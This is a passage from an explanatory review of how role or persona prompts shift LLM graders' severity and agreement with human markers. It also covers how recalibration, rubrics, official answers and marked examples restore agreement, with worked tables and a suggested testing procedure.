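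Matching the persona to the subject made little difference for five of the six models, and only Qwen2.5-7B did clearly worse with mismatched personas. This supports the view that a role adds no expertise. But the test may have been hard for experts, because the judges saw summaries of about 80 tokens instead of whole documents, which left little technical detail for an expert to use.

Part of GPT-4o's change seems to be a change in severity, possibly in the opposite direction from the one in the medical-student study. On the open-ended queries, several personas lowered its estimates of how well search systems performed to below the estimates based on human judgements. Mohtadi and colleagues interpret shifts of this kind as the judge becoming stricter or more lenient. GPT-4o's ranking of the systems stayed fairly close to the human-based ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90 without a persona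 and between 0.86 and 0.94 with one. Averaging over many documents makes such a ranking more stable than any single judgement, so GPT-4o's judgements of particular documents could still have changed.

### The same role on two exams

Roles also affect how newer models grade student work. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with neutral, strict and lenient roles on two university exams, a 35-point exam in computer vision and a machine learning exam worth about 65 points. Even the neutral prompt describes the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant", so the study compares roles but can't show how the models grade without one.

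In the table, the first figure is the model's average mark minus the human average, and the figure in brackets is its average error, ignoring direction.

| Model | Exam | Neutral | Strict | Lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Computer vision | −1.65 (2.43) | −4.25 (4.43) | +1.13 (2.25) |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | +1.23 (3.54) | −1.38 (3.70) | +5.83 (6.29) |
| GPT-5.4 | Computer vision | −4.45 (4.69) | −6.81 (6.90) | +1.00 (2.69) |
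| GPT-5.4 | Machine learning | −1.95 (4.30) | −3.61 (5.11) | +7.94 (8.30) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Computer vision | −0.82 (1.86) | −2.09 (2.75) | +0.82 (1.79) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | +1.18 (3.40) | −1.00 (3.67) | +3.46 (4.48) |

Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly on the computer-vision exam, where the strict role lowered its average from 3.24 to 5.02 points below the human average.

The strict role lowered GPT-5.5's average by 2.6 points on both exams. Its error nearly doubled on the computer-vision exam, where it was already too strict, but barely changed on the machine-learning exam, where it had been slightly generous. The lenient role's effect on GPT-5.4 differed even more between exams. It reduced the model's error from 4.69 to 2.69 on one and raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the other, so testing only one exam would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

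Yet the lenient role had quite a regular effect on the marks themselves. It raised GPT-5.4's marks by about 15 per cent of the total points on both exams, GPT-5.5's by 7 to 8 per cent, and Gemini's by 4 to 5 per cent. So the size of the shift depended mostly on the model, while its effect on agreement depended on how high the model's marks were to begin with. The strict role's effect was less regular, shifting the two OpenAI models' marks by a larger share of the total points on the computer-vision exam than on the other.

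This is what the leniency view predicts, and it makes the dependence on the task less mysterious.

The strict role also contains direct orders, such as "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The researchers tested the role with and without these orders on three open-weights models. Calling the teaching assistant harsh, without the orders, raised the average error by less than 2 points out of 35. Adding the orders raised the average error to between 20 and 26 points. The expert prompt in the medical-student study contains no such orders, so its comparatively small effect is unsurprising.

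### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to compare how a leading model from 2026 grades student work with and without a role while the rest of the prompt stays the same, though one may exist that is hard to find. The usual way of testing grading prompts doesn't provide this comparison, because researchers often keep the role the same and change everything else.

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compares four models with and without a rubric. Even its minimal prompt describes the model as "a rigorous and concise examiner". In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, Lundgren (2024) had GPT-4 grade 60 master's essays in political science with four prompts, all of which gave it the role of a teaching assistant. On a scale from 1 to 7, the teachers' grades averaged 4.95, while GPT-4's averaged 5.60 with the simplest prompt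 and between 5.03 and 5.30 with the others. Because every prompt included the role, it can't explain the differences between them, but it might have raised or lowered all four averages.

The missing test would take little work, because the researchers who compared roles on the two computer-science exams have released their data, which cover 1,608 exam scripts, each marked by two people. Deleting the sentence about the teaching assistant from the neutral prompt would create the no-role condition. Replacing it with "You are an expert in computer vision" on one exam, and with the equivalent sentence on the other, would test a plain expert role with no instructions on how strictly to mark. With this many scripts, even a shift of a fraction of a point should be detectable.

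### Where the tests agree and conflict

None of these tests showed that an expert role reliably brings a model's judgements closer to people's. The gains were small or uncertain. GPT-4 agreed with people on one more comparison out of 25 in each of its two fields, and LLaMA-3.1-70B gained a few hundredths of QWK on factual search queries. The tests also suggest that explicit instructions about strictness change a model's judgements much more than a job title does, and that a persona with no relevant expertise can change them too.

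Findings on model strength conflict. Model size is a poor guide to how strongly a model reacts to a role. Qwen3-4B was far steadier than LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has twice as many parameters. Among the 17 open-weights models that marked the computer-vision exam, parameter count correlated only weakly with how much the strict role multiplied the error (a rank correlation of −0.21, which could easily be chance). Ability at the task may be a better guide, since the models that judged right-or-wrong answers most accurately were very steady, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o reacted more than GPT-4o-mini on search results. Strong models may ignore a role mainly when the task has an answer they can check.

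The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. GPT-3.5 was less sensitive to the evaluator role when it analysed a summary before scoring it. But among the five small judges, reasoning at length narrowed the gap between the best and worst persona in two and widened it in three, most of all in Phi-4-mini, where it grew from 1.06 to 11.74 points. A short analysis may keep a model focused on the text it is rating, while long reasoning may give it more chances to apply the persona's instructions, but this is only a guess because the two studies used such different models and tasks.

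When the role contains no instructions about strictness, the direction of the effect is the hardest part to predict. GPT-4o gave medical students higher scores when told to act as an expert rater, but apparently became stricter with several personas when rating search results. Testing for a general rule would require giving the same plain expert sentence to a dozen models on several kinds of graded work. If scores rose almost everywhere, this view would be wrong and the leniency view would be much better supported. If scores rose in some models and fell in others, but each model's scores moved the same way on every task, the effect would depend on the model, and users could measure it once per model. If the direction varied by task within a model, users would have to measure it again for every new kind of work.

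## Whether recalibration or an explicit standard restores agreement

If an expert role only makes a model more lenient, the model's scores are too high by a roughly constant amount, and subtracting that amount should restore agreement with human raters. If the model lacks the experts' standard, its errors also differ from student to student, and subtracting a constant can't correct them. The model then needs information about the standard, such as a rubric, a correct answer or work the experts have already marked.

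### What subtracting a constant can fix

Take the difference between the model's score and the human score for each student. The mean of the squared differences splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-h_i)^2 = (\bar{m}-\bar{h})^2 + \text{Var}(m-h)$$

Here *m* is the model's score, *h* is the human score, bars mark averages, and the variance uses *n* as its divisor. The split works because each difference equals the average difference plus a deviation from it. When that sum is squared, the cross terms cancel across all the scores because deviations from an average add up to zero.

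Subtracting the average difference from every model score makes the first part zero but leaves the second unchanged, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't affect how much the differences vary.

The table applies this to four invented students, A to D.

| | Doctors | Lenient model | Model that rewards many questions | Same model after learning the doctors' standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
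| A | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| D | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Average difference | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mean squared difference | | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| After subtracting the average difference | | 0 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The lenient model scores everyone 0.4 points too high, so subtracting 0.4 makes its scores match the doctors' exactly. The model that rewards asking many questions is also 0.4 points too high on average, but it overrates A, who asked many routine questions, and underrates D, who asked a few good ones. Subtracting 0.4 leaves most of its error in place, and its scores still have zero correlation with the doctors' scores.

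If this model learned what the doctors value from a rubric or some marked examples, it might give the scores in the last column. Those are still too high, but subtracting a constant now removes nearly all the error. The two models without this teaching have the same average difference, so we can't tell from score inflation alone which problem a model has.

The same split applies to the medical-student study, assuming, as before, that GPT-4o's ICC with the doctors started at 0.57 and that the expert prompt changed only the level of its scores. Under these assumptions, the variance of the differences was about 0.058 with both prompts, while the squared average difference rose from 0.011 to 0.056 with the expert prompt. Subtracting a constant from the scores would remove about half of the mean squared difference under the expert prompt and about a sixth under the baseline prompt. The two prompts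 would then be equally accurate.

Some of the remaining variance comes from the human raters' own errors, so even a perfect rater wouldn't get it down to zero.

### How far recalibration goes

Sunkavalli tested recalibration on the 12 models that scored Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' root-mean-square error averaged 191 points. Subtracting a constant estimated from ten human-scored essays reduced it to 167 on other essays. Using 30 essays to estimate the constant reduced it to 162, and using 100 reduced it to 160. Ten essays were therefore enough for most of the improvement, but most of the error remained even with 100.

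The published averages and errors let us split the error for each model.

| Model | Typical error | Share of mean squared difference due to average difference | Typical error after subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 243 | 60% | about 153 |
| Nova Lite | 216 | 47% | about 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 170 | 11% | about 160 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 183 | 3% | about 180 |

Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the 12 models, but it would have the smallest if each model's average difference from the human scores were subtracted. Llama 3.3 70B would then have the largest, although its average score was among the closest to the human average. Choosing a model by raw error could therefore mean rejecting one that ranks the essays better and only needs a correction.

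Recalibration also moves students across a pass mark in both directions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays, judged by the human scores. Subtracting a constant reduced this to 10 per cent but raised wrongful passes from 1 to 16 per cent, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the mark.

The results for university essays are similar. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, analysed the 761 psychology essays from the OPRAISE project. They estimated corrections on 153 essays and tested them on the other 608. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, whose marks were too low on average.

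| Correction | Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | Average error, in marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.393 | 7.39 |
| Add 3.9 marks | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| Match the human average and spread | 0.491 | 7.58 |

Adding a constant to the scores improved both measures for Claude but made no reliable difference for Gemini 3 Flash, whose average was already close to the human one. For Claude, the difference between its average and the human average accounted for only about 14 per cent of the mean squared difference. Removing it would leave a typical error of about 8.9 marks, compared with about 10 if every essay were given the same average mark.

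Matching the spread made Claude's marks less accurate while raising QWK, which seems contradictory. A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose the human marks have a standard deviation of 10, the model's marks have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation is 0.5, and the averages are equal. The mean squared difference is then

$$5^2 + 10^2 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 5 \times 10 = 75$$

Stretching the model's marks to a standard deviation of 10 raises the average squared gap between them and the human marks to 100, which is no better than giving everyone the average mark. The gap grows because stretching enlarges the errors in the model's marks along with the real differences they capture. But the squared gap expected by chance also grows, from 125 to 200, so QWK rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

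In this example, the original marks had the spread that minimizes squared error. With a correlation of 0.5, the best predictions have half the spread of the human marks. A narrow range can therefore result from poor prediction of which essays the markers will like. When it does, stretching the range doesn't help, and the model needs to learn more about what the markers value.

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, are more optimistic about recalibration. They told 22 models to act as "an expert essay rater" and score American school essays from 1 to 6. Eighteen of the models, all open-weights, scored 1,000 essays. Of these models' scores, 97 per cent were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 per cent of human raters' scores. Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each score should begin on the model's scale, and tested these cutoffs on the rest.

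| Score used | QWK |
| --- | --- |
| Best single model, uncorrected | 0.575 |
| Best single model, recalibrated | 0.538 |
| Average of the best three models, recalibrated | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone, recalibrated | 0.688 |
| Best three models plus essay length, recalibrated | 0.758 |

The last figure is close to the 0.745 that two human raters reach with each other on these essays. Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, rather than the models' capacity, limits this kind of scoring. But recalibrating the models' scores alone gave only 0.621, and essay length did better without a language model. Length improved agreement because it carried new information about what these raters rewarded, or at least about what usually went with it. Using length could therefore restore agreement without improving the grading, and Rangel and Davalos advise against using it for important decisions.

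More elaborate corrections need more human scores. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Morandi compared a linear correction with a flexible one that can bend differently along the scale. The linear correction reproduced the distribution of human scores about twice as well with 100 human-scored items, but the flexible one was better on every measure with 1,500. A teacher with one class's essays will rarely have enough human scores to fit more than a constant or linear correction.

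### Rubrics and official answers

If a model lacks a standard, the prompt can supply one. How well this works depends on what the text adds to what the model has already learned.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers written by language models. On 12 questions, Lin first removed the scoring criteria and level descriptions but kept the official answer, then removed the official answer too.

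| What the graders received | ICC among the six graders |
| --- | --- |
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria alone had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well made the graders disagree much more and raised their scores by 7.4% of full marks. Scores can therefore rise because a grader has lost its standard, even if its role stays the same, so not every rise in scores is evidence for the leniency view.

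The official answer mattered most on questions the models couldn't solve themselves. Without it, they could still tell good answers from poor ones on a maths question and a civics question that they could solve. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, removing it cut the spread of scores by about two-thirds. This fits the missing-expertise view well, because the official answer supplied knowledge that a job title could not.

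However, Lin measured agreement between models, and no human marked the answers. Six models can agree on the official answer while disagreeing with examiners about how much credit a partly correct response deserves. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks with no official answer, and whatever guidance the models had, they gave different writers' essays almost the same score. A medical student's conversation is more like those essays than like a civics question, so Lin's results are weak evidence of whether a rubric would help there.

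Written rules mattered more in a study of Thai bar-exam essays. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an agreement coefficient of 0.77 among three models given both the grading regulation and a model answer. Without the regulation it fell to 0.57, and without the model answer to 0.47. The regulation may contain partial-credit rules that can't be inferred from a good answer, whereas Lin's criteria may mostly have repeated what the official answer implied. The human examiners agreed with one another at only 0.36, so the models' higher agreement doesn't show that they had learned the examiners' standard.

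For the British psychology essays, a fuller rubric didn't help. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, using the 153 essays they had set aside for this purpose. They combined three versions of each of three parts:

- The criteria were absent, condensed into short grade boundaries, or given as the university's full rubric.
- The calibration information was absent, gave the share of essays in each grade band, or gave those shares with a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle.
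- The scoring strategy was to give a mark directly, to assess each criterion first, or to choose a grade band first.

Because all 27 prompts kept the "experienced" examiner role, these results can't show what the role did.

Compared with no rubric, the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks and made almost no difference to Claude or GPT-5.4. Information about the usual share of each grade helped Claude and Gemini by nearly half a mark but didn't help GPT-5.4. The warning about bunching made Claude slightly less accurate and didn't improve the other two, evidently because telling a model about a bias doesn't show it which essays it has misjudged.

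Even with the best prompt for each model, much of the disagreement remained on the other 608 essays. No single model exceeded a QWK of 0.609 at Cambridge, 0.409 at Nottingham or 0.334 at Manchester Metropolitan. Most of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge remained after the researchers adjusted for the different mix of grades. The universities may have different marking conventions that their rubrics don't state, although differences in the assignments or the students' writing could also explain the gap.

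*Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, an earlier analysis of the same prompts by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, shows how badly an untested prompt can perform. At one university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error of 5.84 marks and the worst had 10.94. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 6.95. Picking the best and worst of so many combinations exaggerates the gap, but a model told to act as an "experienced" examiner is clearly not grading like an expert if it does much worse than giving every essay the same mark.

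A detailed rubric may add little, partly because models don't necessarily treat its criteria as separate. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied how 25 small base models, which had no training in following instructions, scored English writing. They located patterns of internal activity associated with criteria such as grammar and vocabulary, and strengthened one pattern at a time. When an essay had poor grammar, strengthening the grammar pattern changed the score only about 2 per cent more than strengthening an unrelated pattern. The models behind commercial chatbots are much larger and have further training, so they may separate the criteria better.

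### Work that experts have already marked

Marked examples can show parts of a standard that a rubric leaves out, such as how much credit a half-right answer gets. They also show how high the scores generally run, so they could correct both a model's leniency and gaps in its knowledge of the standard.

In a small study at Kyoto University, *Prompt Engineering for Automated Essay Scoring in Higher Education*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to act as a professional university teaching assistant and grade students' reports on academic reading. With the role alone, the average error was 16.56 points. Adding seven marked examples lowered it to 11.77, and adding structured reasoning and a fixed output format lowered it to 7.92.

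The error was still large with the role in the prompt, and adding examples reduced it. The study didn't test a prompt without the role, so we can't tell whether the role itself helped. We also can't tell whether the examples taught GPT-4o to rank the reports better or only to use the right part of the scale. That would require the average signed difference, but the published standard deviations seem to describe the size of the errors regardless of direction. The typical error, which gives large mistakes more weight, hardly changed in the last step (from 14.80 to 14.48), so GPT-4o still misjudged some reports badly.

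A much larger test suggests that examples help more when the model gets guidance on using them. *TeachGrade* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave a model 20 teacher-marked answers for each of 12 kinds of Chinese exam task. Its method turns these answers into general rules about how the teachers award credit, then looks up comparable marked steps when grading a new answer. Across 3,829 answers, the average QWK rose from 0.75 to 0.85.

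On four of the tasks, the researchers also tried simpler ways of using the marked answers.

| What the model used | Average QWK |
| --- | --- |
| Question, reference information and rubric | 0.71 |
| Five marked examples added | 0.73 |
| Five examples chosen for similarity added | 0.76 |
| Full method | 0.80 |
| Full method without the rubric | 0.78 |

Five plain examples helped only a little. The full method worked nearly as well without the rubric, so the teachers' marks must have provided much of the same information. The full method also grades each answer twice, which may account for part of its advantage over the simpler versions. Because QWK depends on both the level and the order of scores, the gain doesn't show which of the two views is right.

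For tasks like scoring the medical students' conversations, examples would need to show why a doctor gave each score. A transcript marked 2 and another marked 4 differ in many ways, and a model could easily learn that longer conversations score higher. Choosing examples of similar length and including the doctors' reasons would make that mistake less likely.

### Copying one rater

When experts disagree, a model can't match all of them, but it might learn to match one. In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual persona description with a record of one person's decisions. They collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of AI responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also answer "neutral". They gave the model up to eight of a person's earlier judgements, sometimes with that person's explanation of each, and had it predict the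 next one.

In the best setup, giving the model examples of a rater's judgements raised its accuracy by 9.9 percentage points for harmlessness and 5.8 for helpfulness. Averaged over all models and numbers of examples, examples with explanations worked better than judgements alone. Another person's judgements helped far less, so the model had learned something specific to the rater and not just the format of the task.

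The method may have picked up something fairly simple, since it didn't beat a rule that always predicts each person's most common answer. The trait that carried over best from one task to the other was how often a person chose "neutral". This resembles severity more than expertise, because it is a habit of using the scale and has little to do with which response is better. Still, on judgements where a person disagreed with the group, the model gave that person's exact answer about 36 per cent of the time, whereas a prediction based on the group's view would always be wrong.

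Human scores can also correct the average of persona-based ratings when the persona imitates raters poorly. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this when estimating an AI system's overall quality. Its personas describe raters' social and demographic characteristics, not their expertise. As a simplified example, suppose predictions based on persona ratings average 3.6 over 1,000 conversations. If the predictions average 0.4 too high on 50 conversations that people also rated, the corrected estimate is 3.2. If those 50 conversations or their raters aren't typical, the method gives more weight to the underrepresented types of conversation or rater.

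The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. A medical school could use it to estimate how well a whole year group reasons. It wouldn't make any one student's score fair, because errors that cancel out in an average remain in individual scores.

### Checking a prompt with and without the role

None of these studies recalibrated the same model with and without a role. That comparison would distinguish between the two views most directly, and anyone with a set of human-marked work can run it.

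The sample should cover weak, average and strong work, and two people should mark at least part of it independently. Their level of agreement shows how much agreement to expect from the model. The grader then splits the sample at random into two parts and sets one aside.

With the other part, the grader scores every piece using the baseline prompt and again using the same prompt with only the role added. The model version and settings stay the same. Several runs of each prompt show how much the scores vary by chance. For each prompt, the grader calculates three things:

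- the average difference from the human scores
- absolute agreement, using an absolute-agreement ICC or QWK
- rank agreement, using Spearman's correlation

Next, the grader subtracts each prompt's average difference from that prompt's scores and recalculates absolute agreement. One prompt's average difference shouldn't be used for the other, since the role may have changed it.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
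| --- | --- | --- |
| The role moves the average but not rank agreement, and the prompts are equally accurate after subtraction | The role changes only severity | Leave the role out, and recalibrate if necessary |
| The role improves rank agreement, and its scores are more accurate after subtraction | The role brings out useful judgement | Keep the role and recalibrate |
| The role lowers rank agreement | The role distracts from the criteria or produces more tied scores | Leave the role out |
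| Rank agreement is far below that of two humans under both prompts | The model lacks the raters' standard | Add an official answer or marked examples, then test again |

A change in the average score is much easier to detect than a change in agreement. When Sunkavalli compared versions of a model, 20 essays scored by both versions were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts in severity. The smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the 95 per cent intervals for QWK were typically ±0.18 with 50 essays. Scoring the same essays with both prompts reduces the uncertainty, but a QWK difference of 0.03 on one class's essays will still be very weak evidence that agreement has changed.

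Finally, the grader applies the chosen prompt and its constant, without further changes, to the work set aside at the start. This step matters most when the grader has tried several prompts, because the one that does best on a small sample will have done so partly by chance. If its advantage disappears on the set-aside work, the simpler prompt is the better choice. The grader needs to repeat the check when the provider updates the model, because the new version may grade much more strictly than the old one, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on the Brazilian essays.
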